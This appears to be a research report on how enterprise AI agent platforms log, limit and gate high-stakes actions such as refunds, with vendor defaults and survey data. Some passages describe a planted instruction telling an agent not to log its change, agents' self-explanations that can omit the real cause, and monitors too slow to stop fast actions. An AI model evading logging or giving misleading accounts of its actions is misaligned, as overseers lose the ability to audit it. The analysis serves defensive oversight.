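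Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* says the gateway reports on all agent interactions at the network level and sends the data to Agent Observability, Google's monitoring tool for agents. Security teams can investigate further in Cloud Logging and Cloud Trace. The gateway can read the details of a request only if the request uses MCP. If an agent issues a refund through a payment service's ordinary web interface, the gateway's record may show the connection to the service but not the refund.

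For the Gemini Enterprise application, the gateway handles only the agent's outbound traffic, so any record of the message that started the run has to come from another log. Google Cloud's general audit logs always record administrative changes, but for most services they record data access only if the customer turns it on.

On AWS and Google, an investigator also has to check which mode a rule was in, because a rule in log-only or audit mode can produce an entry that looks like a refusal even though the call went through.

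ServiceNow stores each agent run as an execution plan, which records the tasks and tools involved. That covers much of the list, and the history of a ticket or personnel record shows what changed as a result. AI Control Tower works at a higher level. According to ServiceNow in TechTarget's *ServiceNow touts AI governance for its Autonomous Workforce*, it flags patterns, such as an agent handing too many requests to people, and suggests remedies to the manager. This could reveal that the refund agent has been performing poorly for a month, but someone investigating a single television refund would still need the execution plan.

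### How long the records last

| Record | How long it lasts by default |
|---|---|
| Copilot Studio transcripts | 30 days |
| Agent 365 activity | 30 days |
| Purview audit log for Copilot Studio | 180 days |
| Dataverse audit log | Until someone deletes it or sets a limit |
| Salesforce Setup Audit Trail | 180 days |
| AWS CloudTrail event history | 90 days |
| AWS CloudWatch logs | Until someone sets a limit |
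| Google Cloud administrative audit logs | 400 days |
| Google Cloud data access logs, where enabled | 30 days |

Customers can extend most of these retention periods. Microsoft says Purview can keep entries for up to 10 years with extra licenses. Customers can also copy CloudTrail and Google logs to storage they control. Microsoft says Agent 365 deletes its data after 30 days and has no data from before the customer bought a license or started a trial.

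Because retention periods differ, an investigator may find only part of the record. Suppose the retailer finds the duplicate refund in a quarterly review, 80 days after the payment. Purview still has an entry with the ID of a transcript, but the entry shows little more than that a conversation took place. The transcript itself is gone because Copilot Studio deletes transcripts after 30 days, according to a Microsoft support article. The Agent 365 record of the tool call is gone too.

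Administrators have to set a longer retention period before anyone needs the older entries. Dataverse, for example, stamps each audit entry with the retention period in force when the entry was written. If an administrator extends the period from 30 to 90 days after finding a problem, existing entries may still be deleted after 30 days. A company that reviews refunds once a quarter should probably keep records of tool calls and approvals for at least a year.

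### Whose name is on the refund?

If the complaints agent uses the finance manager's credentials to issue a $900 refund at 2:10 a.m., the payment service's log records that the finance manager issued it. The entry identifies the correct account but hides the fact that the agent acted. A shared account hides this too, but its log entry doesn't identify anyone in particular.

If each agent has its own account, an investigator can tell that an agent acted, but not which employee asked it to. A useful log entry names both the person who made the request and the account that carried it out. Agent 365 records the user when an agent acts on that user's behalf, and since September 2025 Dataverse has been able to distinguish changes by AI agents from changes by people, according to Microsoft's *Dataverse Auditing* (2025).

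A careless search can miss entries even in a log that records both names. *Monitoring Agents and SaaS AI Platforms with Microsoft Agent 365*, by the security company LevelBlue, explains that the AgentId field in Microsoft Defender holds the ID of the agent that made a call. When a person starts the run, that field contains only zeros, and the refund agent's ID is in the TargetAgentId field instead. An investigator who searches only AgentId would miss every run that a person started.

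### Connecting one system's records to another's

The $900 refund leaves traces in the inbox, the agent platform, the approval flow and the payment service, and each may use a different ID. IDs can differ even within one product. In February 2026, an administrator posted *How can I view or log user conversation errors* (Arslan, 2026) on Microsoft's support forum about a Copilot Studio error. The user's error message included a conversation ID, but the page for looking up the agent's activity required a run ID.

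Without a shared ID, the investigator has to match records by time and amount. That works for one $900 refund on a quiet night but not for two $60 refunds in the same minute, particularly if one log uses local time and another, like Purview's, uses UTC.

Agent 365 can bring some of these records together. Microsoft said in November 2026 that on supported platforms, including some from other vendors, it shows what an agent was asked, which tools it called and whether it succeeded. Parts of this were in preview at the time. For custom and third-party agents, the developer decides what to send. Both Agent 365 and Salesforce's beta export use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for this kind of data. A common format makes records easier to load into one tool, but it doesn't show that two of them concern the same refund.

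A company's own archive can also be incomplete. Microsoft offers an interface for exporting employees' conversations with its AI products, but says the interface excludes agents made in Copilot Studio. An archive built on it would contain an employee's chats with Microsoft 365 Copilot but nothing from the refund agent.

The retailer's developers can solve most of this themselves. The refund service could create one ID for each request and attach it to the order, the approval and the payment. If the service already sends the payment provider an idempotency key to prevent duplicate payments, that key can serve as the ID.

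### When privacy removes the evidence

A complaint may contain a home address, a card number or a medical reason for needing a refund quickly, which is a good reason not to copy it into a log that many administrators can read. Agent 365 redacts sensitive data from messages and from tools' inputs and outputs, and Dataverse masks protected fields in its audit log. A company can also set Purview to keep conversation text for zero days.

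Redaction is a problem when it removes the detail in dispute. If the agent refunded the wrong order, an entry that records only the call to the refund tool isn't enough, because the investigator needs the order number.

Restricting who can read prompts and responses is often better than deleting them. In Purview, only members of a special role group can see them. Microsoft says it stores employees' prompts in their mailboxes, where a legal team can search them and protect them from deletion. This helps when a clerk makes the request but probably not when a customer does, because the customer has no mailbox in the retailer's tenant.

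The refund service could log the order number, the amount, the rule or approver, and the payment reference, and leave the customer's complaint in the inbox with tighter access. That would be enough to answer most questions about a refund without duplicating the complaint.

### What a missing entry means

An investigator who finds no record of a second refund can't conclude that there wasn't one. The session may have been anonymous, someone may have turned off logging, or the data may never have reached the log. In LevelBlue's lab, Agent 365 accepted data for days and the sending software received a success message each time, but the Defender table that analysts search stayed empty because nobody had switched on a connector.

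A search can also miss recent actions because records take time to appear. Purview entries can take between 30 minutes and 24 hours to appear in search results, according to an older Microsoft page, and transcripts take up to 30 minutes to reach Dataverse, according to the security vendor Akto. A search at 9 a.m. for a refund made at 8:45 may therefore find nothing.

People can also delete entries. Microsoft lets anyone with the right privilege erase the change history of a single Dataverse record, so that companies can honor customers' requests to delete their data. Dataverse can log that deletion, but the deleted details are gone. If the person under investigation might have that privilege, the company needs a copy of the history that this person can't change.

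To test the logs, the retailer can issue a refund in a test environment, wait a day and try to find all six items. It should repeat the test after any change to the agent, its licenses or its logging.

### Watching and stopping

Monitoring software reads activity as it happens and may raise an alert, but whether it can prevent a loss depends on how fast it is and what actions it can take. At ten a minute, the 300 fraudulent $60 requests would take 30 minutes. The shortest delay Microsoft gives for activity to appear in a Purview search is also 30 minutes, so all the requests would have been made before the first one appeared.

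Some monitoring products can also block requests. Salesforce's Transaction Security Policies, part of Event Monitoring, can refuse an agent's request for an unusually large set of records or a restricted field. They are better at stopping data theft than improper refunds, because an agent that looks up one order and refunds $900 hasn't retrieved anything unusual.

AI Control Tower and Agent 365 mostly give people information that they then have to act on. A ServiceNow spokesperson told TechTarget that a manager can step into an agent's work at any time. This is useful for a long task, such as troubleshooting a network connection, but a refund takes seconds, so a manager would have to be watching at the right moment to step in.

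### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

Microsoft says its activity page in Teams can show an agent's "thought process", an optional explanation of its reasoning, next to the trigger and the tool calls. For the $900 refund, it might read, "The customer reported a cracked screen within the return period, so I issued a refund." An investigator may be inclined to accept this explanation without checking further.

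The model writes that sentence the way it writes everything else, by producing text that fits the conversation. Nothing in this process checks the explanation against what led to the refund. The explanation is plausible because the customer did report a cracked screen, but it would be just as plausible if a hidden line in the email had prompted the refund, or if the model had confused two orders. Reasoning that the model writes before a tool call has the same weakness, since it can leave out something that influenced the choice.

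An attacker may also influence the explanation. In ServiceNow's demonstration, the agent received a planted instruction not to log its change. Such an instruction can work if the agent writes its own log, but not if the gateway or payment service records every call regardless of what the model outputs.

A better way to find the cause is to run the case again. The retailer could give the same version of the agent the same email 50 times in a test environment with no real payments, then another 50 times without the suspicious line. If the agent issued the refund in 48 of the first 50 runs and 3 of the second 50, the line was very probably the cause. This test is possible only if the retailer kept the original email, the instructions, the model version and the results of the order lookup. The agent's explanation can still suggest which line to remove first.

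## How much can administrators configure, and what is on by default?

The retailer's administrator could block the payment connector, cap refunds at $500, send larger ones to a supervisor and log every payment. Setting up these controls takes time, and some require a developer. Until someone sets them up, the complaints agent runs on its platform's default settings.

### The five platforms compared

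In this table, "admin" means an administrator can impose the control on many agents and the people who build those agents can't remove it. "Builder" means whoever builds an agent decides whether to include the control and can remove it later.

| Control | Copilot Studio | Agentforce | ServiceNow | Google | AWS AgentCore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connector limits | Off: every connector is open. Admin | On for outside addresses that custom code calls. Admin | On: an administrator has to install each spoke. Admin | On for traffic through Agent Gateway (generally available July 2026). Admin | On: a gateway offers only the targets a developer registers. Builder |
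| Action scope | Off: every action in a permitted connector is open. Admin, for most connectors | On: an agent has only the actions its maker assigns. Builder for actions, admin for records | On: the agent has its user's permissions. Builder | On: an agent needs access to each server it uses. Admin | The agent can do whatever its role permits. Builder, within any cap an administrator sets |
| Rules on input values | Off. Admin, through an outside checking service (preview) | Off. Builder, in an action's code; admin, for changes to Salesforce records | Off. Admin, for changes to ServiceNow records | Off. Admin, through plain-language rules that a model interprets | Off until someone attaches a policy engine (generally available March 2026). Admin |
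| Approval steps | Off. Builder (switch for each tool in development, September 2026) | Off. Builder | The builder chooses supervised or autonomous for each tool | Off. Builder | Off. Builder |
| Limits on event triggers | Off: makers can add triggers. Admin | Off, but someone has to build a flow that starts the agent | On for ready-made IT workflows until the customer activates them | Off: employees can schedule agents they built | Off, but a developer has to set up each trigger |
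| Logging | On for transcripts; tool calls need Agent 365. Admin | On for changes to settings; record access needs Event Monitoring. Admin | On: each run has an execution plan | On for administrative changes, mostly off for data access. Admin | On for changes to settings, off for high-volume operations. Admin |

On AWS, administrators and developers differ only in their permissions. A developer who can edit a gateway can also detach its policy engine, so the "admin" entries in that column are accurate only if the company gives the two roles separate permissions.

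By default, most of the platforms place some limit on what an agent can access, but none limits the size of a refund or requires a supervisor to approve it. The retailer has to build both of those controls.

This matters because an audit log will often record that someone turned off a default control, but it has no entry for a control that nobody thought to build. To find missing approval steps, an administrator has to check the agents one by one or look up which of them have a refund tool.

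### How Copilot Studio's data policies became binding

As of October 2024, enforcement of data policies for agents (then called copilots) was off by default in every tenant, according to Microsoft's *Configure data loss prevention policies for copilots*. An administrator had to turn it on separately by running a command in PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool. Until the administrator did so, agents could keep using the payment connector even if a data policy blocked it.

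That command had three settings, which cloudscout.one's *Copilot Studio* (2025) lists in its copy of a Microsoft notice:

| Setting | Agents already in use | Updates to those agents |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled (the default) | Run with no policy checks | Go through with no policy checks |
| Soft-enabled | Run with no policy checks | Fail if the agent breaks a policy |
| Enabled | Have to comply | Have to comply |

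An administrator could also exempt a single agent, or apply the policies only to agents created after a chosen date. The second option made sense for a company that wanted to be strict with new agents without breaking old ones.

On January 6, 2025, Microsoft announced that it would enforce data loss prevention policies in Copilot Studio by default. According to Microsoft's *Troubleshoot data loss prevention policy enforcement for Copilot Studio*, tenants moved to the "soft-enabled" setting during January and February, and the default was to become "enabled" by March. Exempted agents went through the same two stages, and the exemption command stopped working. Microsoft now describes enforcement as mandatory for all tenants, with no exemptions.

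The change could break working agents, and Microsoft warned of production outages at companies whose policies blocked new connectors by default. Copilot Studio's own features count as connectors in a data policy, and some, such as the channel that puts an agent on a company's website, were newer than the policies. A strict policy from several years earlier could therefore block the website channel even though no one had decided to block it. A customer who wrote to the agent would see "Sorry, something unexpected happened" and an error code.

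Companies that chose the safer setting for payments were therefore the most exposed in early 2025. An administrator who chooses that setting now will probably need to review new Copilot Studio features as well as new outside services.

Microsoft's change meant that existing data policies were enforced, but it didn't add any. Microsoft leaves every connector open by default, so a tenant with no data policies still had every connector open in April 2025, as it had the year before.

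Microsoft's stricter system, advanced connector policies, is also off by default. It appears to have begun as a rule scheduled for preview in November 2024 and general availability a year later. Microsoft released it in June 2026 and, according to itelio's copy of the notice, then disabled it. Microsoft dropped the Business and Non-business groups from the new system because it had found them ineffective for managing policies, according to a Microsoft page from April 2026.

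According to the same page, Microsoft planned to release the build-time checks that stop makers to Power Automate first, then Copilot Studio, then Power Apps, and to count each release as general availability for that product. Until the checks reached Copilot Studio, a maker could build an agent with a forbidden connector and discover the problem only when the agent ran.

### Where default deny begins

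AWS, Google and ServiceNow all use default deny somewhere, but an administrator has to know what switches it on.

On AgentCore, policy enforcement begins when someone attaches a policy engine to a gateway and sets it to enforce. Until then, a caller who passes the gateway's sign-in check can use any tool behind it, subject to ordinary permissions. An enforcing engine with no policies would refuse every tool call, so it makes sense to write the permits first. When the policy service became generally available in March 2026, AWS offered it in 13 regions, so a company with a gateway elsewhere couldn't attach an engine.

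Google's default deny applies at Agent Gateway, its main checkpoint, which was in private preview in April 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls*, reported on July 30 that the gateway had become generally available, along with Agent Identity and Agent Registry.

New ServiceNow installations start with default deny. ServiceNow kept the permissive rule for upgraded installations so that agents built before the access controls would continue to run, but it recommends default deny for all customers.

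ServiceNow reduces the risk by showing a warning in AI Agent Studio when an agent has no access list. The warning appears on the studio's home page and during agent setup. A maker can overlook the warning, but an administrator of an upgraded installation can check the studio for it.

### Defaults that let agents act

Some defaults determine whether an agent can make changes without asking. In Azure SRE Agent, incident response plans default to Autonomous mode, even though Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents and security alerts. A customer who wants to follow that advice has to change the setting on each plan. Microsoft does recommend Autonomous mode for daily health checks and cost reports, and it is a reasonable default for these tasks because they mostly read data.

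Some Copilot Studio defaults are cautious and others are permissive. New agents require users to sign in with a Microsoft account, according to Microsoft, and a maker has to choose "No authentication" to open an agent to the public. But KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*, from November 30, 2026, reports that every new agent comes with Work IQ, which connects agents to a company's Microsoft 365 data. Work IQ's write operations are on by default, subject to the organization's permissions and policies.

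A retailer's agent meant only to answer questions about opening hours may therefore start with tools that can make changes, and its maker would have to notice and remove them. A read-only default would have been safer, and makers of other agents could have added those tools with a single click.

Microsoft 365 Copilot has a stricter default for its connectors to outside apps, which is to ask the user before each change. If a connector's publisher changes a tool, Copilot starts asking again, even if the user had chosen "Always allow", according to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Federated Connectors Write and Delete Data*. This reset is good because the user agreed to the tool as it was before the publisher changed it.

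Administrators can't stop users from choosing "Always allow", and no single setting makes a connector read-only. They can disable the whole connector, limit who has access to it, or block individual tools. KBY Technologies says Microsoft lists blocking individual tools as an option in its admin center.

### Clouds and business applications

Agentforce and ServiceNow run inside systems where a company has already decided who may see and change which records, and those permissions apply to a new agent from the start. If a retailer's clerks can't change credit limits, an agent that runs as a clerk can't either, even if nobody has written a rule about agents.

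The agent also inherits the retailer's old mistakes in assigning permissions. Suppose the retailer gave all 200 clerks permission to edit supplier records during a busy season in 2019 and never withdrew it. The clerks may not know they have it, but an agent that runs with their permissions could use it the first time a request seems to call for it. On these platforms, reviewing existing roles is probably more useful than any setting for agents.

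AWS and Google sell general-purpose clouds, where developers start with very little and grant an agent the permissions it needs. This makes an old, forgotten permission less likely, at least if the agent has its own new role. But these platforms have no built-in concept of refunds, customers or supervisors, so the retailer's developers have to write every rule about them. AWS offers the most precise control in the table, a fixed rule on any input value, but it takes effect only if developers attach it.

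In Copilot Studio, a company's existing permissions cover only some of what an agent can do. They apply when an agent uses SharePoint with the user's credentials, but many other connectors lead to outside services, where the agent's maker may supply the credentials. Administrators therefore have to check existing permissions and set new limits, and makers with no IT background can create agents before administrators have done either.

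### What costs extra

Microsoft sells several of its controls separately. For the retailer, the main requirements would be:

| What the retailer wants | What it needs |
|---|---|
| An advanced connector policy on one environment | No Managed Environment |
| The same policy across a group of environments | Managed Environments, which require premium licenses |
| Basic figures on its agents, such as sessions and error rates | A qualifying Microsoft 365 subscription |
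| Records of tool calls, and Entra's security features for agents | Agent 365 |
| Conditional Access for agents | Microsoft 365 E7, or Agent 365 with either Entra ID P1 or Microsoft 365 E3 |

Conditional Access, a feature of Entra, allows or refuses a sign-in depending on the circumstances. Microsoft charges for Agent 365 per user. According to KBY Technologies, the E7 plan includes Agent 365, and customers on E5, A5 or Business Premium can add it. The basic usage figures became available without Agent 365 in November 2026, but Digital Matters' *Microsoft Ignite 2026 for Small Organizations* (2026) notes that Microsoft's announcement didn't list which subscriptions qualify.

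Copilot Studio now gives every new agent an identity in Entra, and administrators can't opt out. A company without the right licenses can see those identities but can't apply Conditional Access to them. Many small companies rely on "Security defaults", a preset package of basic sign-in protections, and Conditional Access doesn't work while that package is on. Conditional Access also doesn't cover access by API key, so it wouldn't stop an agent that reaches the payment service with a key.

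Salesforce has a similar division, since its more detailed records of what an agent did depend on Shield Event Monitoring and Data 360.

It's reasonable to charge for analytics, but harder to defend charging for the record of what an agent did, because a small company that can't afford the license may still have an agent that issues refunds. The company can get much of the same protection by logging every payment in its own refund service.

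### How far to rely on a preview

Vendors announce controls long before customers can depend on them. A preview feature can change or disappear, and Microsoft says its previews are not meant for production use. Features in Microsoft's Frontier program are at an even earlier stage, and an administrator has to opt in to get them.

As of early December 2026, some of the most useful controls for high-stakes actions are in preview, including AWS Greenlight, AWS's IAM for agents and Microsoft's Entra identities for other vendors' agents. An "action center" for Agent 365 hadn't reached even a private preview by November 20, according to Digital Matters.

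A company can safely use a preview feature as an additional check on refunds, but it shouldn't be the only control between an agent and the payment service. Companies that turned off older data policies in June 2026 to rely on advanced connector policies may have found that a preview feature was not enough on its own.

### Why vendors leave controls off

Microsoft's most openly stated reason is that requiring "a separate approval for every early idea" can slow adoption, as it argues in its November 2026 guide to governing Copilot Studio. This argument suits vendors, who earn more when customers build more agents, but it isn't wrong. An employee who has to wait three weeks for permission to try a connector that reads a shared calendar may give up or use a tool the IT department doesn't know about.

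Another reason is that strict settings can stop existing agents from working. ServiceNow's permissive rule for upgraded customers and Microsoft's outage warnings in 2025 both come from this problem. A vendor can set a strict default for new customers with little disruption, but the same change for existing customers may turn off an agent that thousands of people use and lead them to complain to the vendor.

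A strict setting can also rule out agents that run without a user present. Microsoft's control on maker-provided credentials was due to become generally available on August 25, 2026, and is off by default, according to itelio's copy of the notice. Microsoft cautions that once it is on, each tool call needs a live user to sign in. The setting applies to existing agents as well as new ones, so the overnight complaints agent would stop working.

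These reasons don't explain every permissive default, because Microsoft chose a stricter default for customers it considered more sensitive. Microsoft's *New connectors disabled by default in GCC High and DoD* describes a 2022 change that turned off new connectors by default in two of its US government clouds. Elsewhere, every maker could use a new connector immediately. Microsoft explained that this forced administrators to watch constantly for new connectors and update their policies afterwards to keep makers from accidentally leaking data.

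Businesses have that problem too. A retailer with one part-time administrator is less able to watch for new connectors than a defense department. The commercial default makes sense if most new connectors are harmless and most customers value speed, but it leaves the extra monitoring to the customers least equipped to do it.

As a compromise, Microsoft suggests varying the strictness by environment. An administrator can use environment routing to send each maker to a personal development environment instead of a shared one, and then apply rules to groups of environments. The retailer could let makers try most connectors in development with invented orders, and permit only a short approved list in production. It should block the real payment service in both, because a refund issued from development costs the retailer as much as one issued from production.

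## How do organizations configure these controls in practice?

The five vendors document most of their default settings, but outsiders usually can't check what customers do with them, because a company's agents run inside its own tenant. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on using public information to detect a loss of control over AI, describes cloud-hosted enterprise agents as "almost entirely opaque" to an outside observer.

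This table ranks the available evidence by how directly it can show companies' actual settings:

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A platform vendor's own data | Settings and use across the whole platform | The vendor chooses what to publish |
| Security companies' checks of customers' tenants | Settings at those customers | The customers may not be typical, and the company sells the remedy |
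| Scans from outside | What anyone on the internet can reach | Private agents are invisible |
| Surveys | What people say their organization does | The people answering may not know |
| Companies' accounts of themselves | How one company says it works | Usually nobody outside has checked |

### What Microsoft has counted

Microsoft has the best data, but most of what it publishes is about how many agents exist. According to Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026), more than 80% of the 500 largest US companies had an active agent in the last 28 days of November 2025. The count covers agents built with Copilot Studio or Agent Builder, a simpler Microsoft tool. An agent was active if it was in production and either had at least one exchange with a user or ran at least once on its own. A company with a single, barely used agent therefore counts the same as one with thousands.

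Microsoft said on November 17, 2026 that the Agent 365 register held more than 50 million agents. Once an administrator connects another vendor's platform, Agent 365 adds that platform's agents automatically, with no code changes or prior review required. The register's size therefore doesn't show that anyone has put a gate on those agents' actions.

A register entry can show an agent's owner, where it was created and which tools it uses. The retailer's complaints agent would have much the same entry whether its refund tool had a $500 limit or none. Registration is still useful, because an administrator can't put a gate on an agent nobody knows about.

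On February 12, 2026, Microsoft (2026) described ten misconfigurations that it sees in real Copilot Studio environments. They include agents that:

- anyone in the organization can use,
- require no sign-in,
- run with their maker's credentials,
- have passwords or keys written into them,
- can send email to addresses that the model chooses,
- have no active owner.

Microsoft's example is a help-desk agent that a support employee connects to a company database through an MCP server. The employee decides that the agent doesn't need authentication because only colleagues will use it. This agent has more than half of the ten problems, and Microsoft says agents like it may be more common than readers expect.

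Microsoft gives no figure for how often the ten problems occur, but it provides search queries for all of them, so a company with Microsoft Defender can count its own cases. Microsoft could probably run similar counts across its customers, but it doesn't seem to have published any.

### What security companies find inside tenants

Several companies that sell agent security products have published figures from their customers' systems. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on one such study, in which Arrakis Security examined thousands of production agents over 12 weeks. Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* gives no date or sample size. Many of its figures are for "agentic chatbots", meaning chat assistants, such as Microsoft Copilot agents and custom GPTs, that can access company systems.

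| Finding | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| No run in the past 60 days | 76% of enabled agents | Arrakis, in Pogorelec |
| At least one unsecured trigger | 22.9% of agents | Arrakis, in Pogorelec |
| Keys or tokens that never expire, stored in the agent's settings | 19% of agents | Arrakis, in Pogorelec |
| Never used since creation | 65.4% of agentic chatbots | Token Security |
| Open to the whole organization | 28.8% of agentic chatbots | Token Security |
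| Both read and write access | 41% of agentic chatbots with outside tools | Token Security |
| Hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth | 51% of agentic chatbots' external actions | Token Security |

OAuth is a standard way to give software limited access without sharing a password. A hard-coded credential usually gives every user of a chatbot the same access, whatever their own permissions.

The Arrakis figures on triggers are probably the most relevant to high-stakes actions. An unsecured trigger accepts requests that the agent can't verify, and in some cases anyone who knows its web address can start the agent. About a quarter of the idle agents had a trigger that someone outside the company could use this way. If 76% of enabled agents were idle, roughly 19% of enabled agents were both idle and open to an outsider. These agents still have their credentials, and nobody is likely to be watching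 them.

Some of those idle agents may be working as their owners intended, since an agent that prepares a quarterly report would look idle for most of the quarter. But a quarterly schedule can't explain the 44% that hadn't run in 180 days.

Arrakis found that 70% of agents connected to at least one sensitive service, and that 99.4% of those had no verified data-loss prevention on that connection. The 99.4% figure is weaker than it sounds because some companies may have controls that Arrakis couldn't confirm. The sensitive services also include marketing platforms and AI models, so some of these connections may matter much less than one to a payment service.

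Token Security's data also suggests that many agents never go through the platforms' gates. Of the agents it found on the major clouds, 81% used customer-managed frameworks such as LangChain instead of a service like AgentCore. Among companies trying the vendors' managed services, only 21% of the agents built on them were in production. A missing gate is less serious on a test agent, unless that agent can reach the real payment service.

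Obsidian Security's figures are harder to use. *AI agents are silently changing how data leaves your apps*, which is undated, says that nearly 40% of agents at the company's customers have medium-to-critical risk factors and that the average customer has more than 800 risky agents. Together, the figures imply an average of about 2,000 agents per customer, so these customers are probably much larger than the retailer.

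Obsidian also says that agents have ten times more access than they need, but it doesn't say how it measures access. If it compares what an agent can reach with what the agent has used, the ratio could mislead. A refund agent might be able to read 10,000 orders and look up only 1,000 of them in a month, but it would still need access to all of them because nobody can predict which customers will complain.

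Security MEA's *BeyondTrust Data Shows 466.7% Growth in Enterprise AI Agents* reports that agents in "many environments" had privileges comparable to those of human administrators. BeyondTrust, which sells identity-security products, does not say what share of environments this was. The 466.7% figure measures growth in the number of agents over a year, not how companies configure them.

All four companies benefit if readers find these numbers alarming. Their customers may also differ from other companies, though it isn't clear how. A company that pays for an agent-security product may have more agents than most, but it may also manage them more carefully.

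### What scans from outside can see

Researchers can find agents that are exposed to the internet without a company's cooperation. Zenity, another agent-security company, says in its undated report *Agentic Recon* that it found tens of thousands of Copilot Studio agents this way, some of which required a sign-in. According to a summary of *Total Recon* (Efrat and Ben Chaim, 2026), a conference talk on Zenity's work, thousands of the agents found across Copilot Studio and other platforms required no authentication.

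Neither source gives the share of all Copilot Studio agents that are open. Some agents have to be open, such as the retailer's customer chat, which must accept messages from strangers. Zenity also notes that finding a public agent isn't by itself evidence of a vulnerability. But some exposures were clearly unintended, such as a confidential document from a Fortune 500 company that Zenity found in one Copilot Studio agent.

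Academic researchers have mostly measured what they can freely download or access. *Scanning the Harness* (September 2026) examined about 2,650 public setups for coding agents and found a security exposure in 15.4%. The most common, at 9.8%, was an MCP server with no fixed version, so its code could change after someone had checked it. The study also includes a rare measurement of waived approvals, finding that 3.8% of setups had a skill that gave broad advance approval for tool use.

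That last figure may make practice look safer than it is, because it comes from public code repositories. Developers may be more careful with files they know strangers will read. Many users also approve tools in their private settings, which a scan of public repositories can't detect.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens and 8.5% used OAuth. Anyone can install these servers, so the figures measure what developers offer rather than what companies run. The same paper cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets, such as passwords and keys, in MCP configuration files. Of these, 2,117 (about 9%) were valid.

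*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) reports that its search may miss servers behind firewalls or on private networks. The most important servers are often among these, since a sensible retailer, for example, would protect its refund service this way.

### What surveys ask

The public figure closest to the use of gates comes from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit industry group. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports answers from 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. One question was about the controls that organizations apply to agents' high-impact or sensitive actions:

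| Control | Share of organizations |
|---|---|
| Policy-based restrictions | 59% |
| Human approval or review | 53% |
| Only logging and monitoring afterwards | 39% |
| Checks or validation at run time | 32% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose several answers.

The 53% is the share of respondents who reported having an approval step for high-stakes actions, not the share of those actions that people approve. The retailer would count toward it if supervisors approved large refunds but agents could issue gift cards freely. So would a company that reviewed every sensitive action, or one whose only approval step covered one action in 1,000. Many organizations probably have no approval step, since 47% of respondents didn't select it, but some of that 47% may be among the 18% who reported no use of agents.

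Even with a random sample of 228, the 53% would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. An online survey of professionals isn't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The survey is more informative about run-as identities. Organizations could again give several answers:

| Identity that agents use | Share of organizations |
|---|---|
| An application's or workload's identity | 52% |
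| A shared service account | 43% |
| The agent's own identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The 31% could include both agents that act as the person making the request and agents that use their maker's credentials, and the second kind is much riskier. The 43% with shared accounts is more clearly a problem.

The detailed survey results show that 32% of organizations can distinguish agents' actions from people's "very clearly". According to Baron's summary, the other 68% can't clearly distinguish them, but they may include organizations that can do it fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator.

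Another Cloud Security Alliance survey used a stricter test and found a lower figure, with only 28% of organizations able to trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments (Strata, 2026). It also found that 44% rely on fixed API keys for their agents and 21% keep a real-time inventory of active agents. Strata, which sells identity software, commissioned the survey of 285 IT and security professionals.

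Small changes in a survey's wording or sample can produce quite different results. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported on April 21 that 65% of respondents had experienced incidents related to AI agents in the past year. Another of its studies put the share with an agent-related security incident at 47%. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026), published on September 1, covers a survey by the research firm EMA on a different problem, agents acting out of scope. This can mean opening the wrong file or paying the wrong customer, so the 65% figure gives little idea of the harm.

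Surveys also show that managers may know little about their own agents. In the April survey, 82% of enterprises had agents they hadn't known about. Yet Rubrik Zero Labs, the research unit of the data-security company Rubrik, found that 80% of leaders reported complete or strong oversight of their agents. Rubrik calls such self-reported figures "undoubtedly high".

Microsoft says that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents at work, based on a survey it commissioned of 1,725 data security leaders in July and August 2025 rather than a count of what employees did. Microsoft also reports that 47% of organizations have dedicated security controls for generative AI, but that could mean a filter on what staff type into a chatbot, which wouldn't stop an agent from issuing a refund.

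In a survey reported in the article *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, November 20, 2026), a quarter of companies ran agents on APIs, the interfaces through which programs use other systems, while four in ten hadn't worked out how those agents would log in. Until a company settles which account an agent uses, it can't give that account narrow permissions.

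### How companies describe their own practice

ServiceNow says its software handles 90% of its employees' IT requests autonomously and resolves cases 99% faster than human staff, according to an undated VentureBeat article. The company made this claim while announcing products that would do the same for customers. The article doesn't explain how ServiceNow counted the requests.

If the figure is accurate, a company can let agents complete a large volume of routine work. It is weaker evidence about high-stakes actions. The first product in ServiceNow's announcement resets passwords, gives employees access to software and troubleshoots networks. A simple password reset is usually less risky than giving someone access to the payroll system, but each could count as one request. The 90% figure also doesn't show whether a manager had to approve access before the agent granted it, since an automated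 workflow can include that step.

ServiceNow says these agents inherit the permission rules that already govern human workers and can't grant themselves additional permissions. The 90% figure doesn't show whether those rules are sound.

The security chief of CVS Health, a US healthcare company with 300,000 employees, described a review at an earlier stage, telling VentureBeat that every AI use case goes through clinical, legal, privacy and security review before it reaches production. This is also a company's own account, but by that account CVS Health doesn't leave the decision to makers. The company was already a ServiceNow customer, though it hadn't publicly committed to the new product.

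Independent researchers have looked more closely at the products than at the companies that use them. AI Agent Index's *AI Agents*, an entry on ServiceNow in a catalog hosted by MIT, records that an agent can ask its user for approval, that its builder can define who may use it, and that decision logs are available. The entry lists "None found" for sandboxing, safety evaluations and third-party testing, which means the researchers found no public information about them, not that ServiceNow does no testing. Because the catalog describes product features, it can't show how many customers turn them on.

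### Why do weak settings persist?

**Unchanged defaults** are the best-supported cause. According to Zenity, for example, Copilot Studio agents used to be public unless a maker changed the setting. After Zenity presented its research at the Black Hat security conference in 2024, Microsoft made sign-in through Entra the default as part of a wider set of security updates.

Nobody seems to have counted open agents before and after the change, so the size of its effect is unknown. Zenity's totals rose from thousands one year to tens of thousands the next, but they don't measure the effect because the later total includes agents that require a sign-in.

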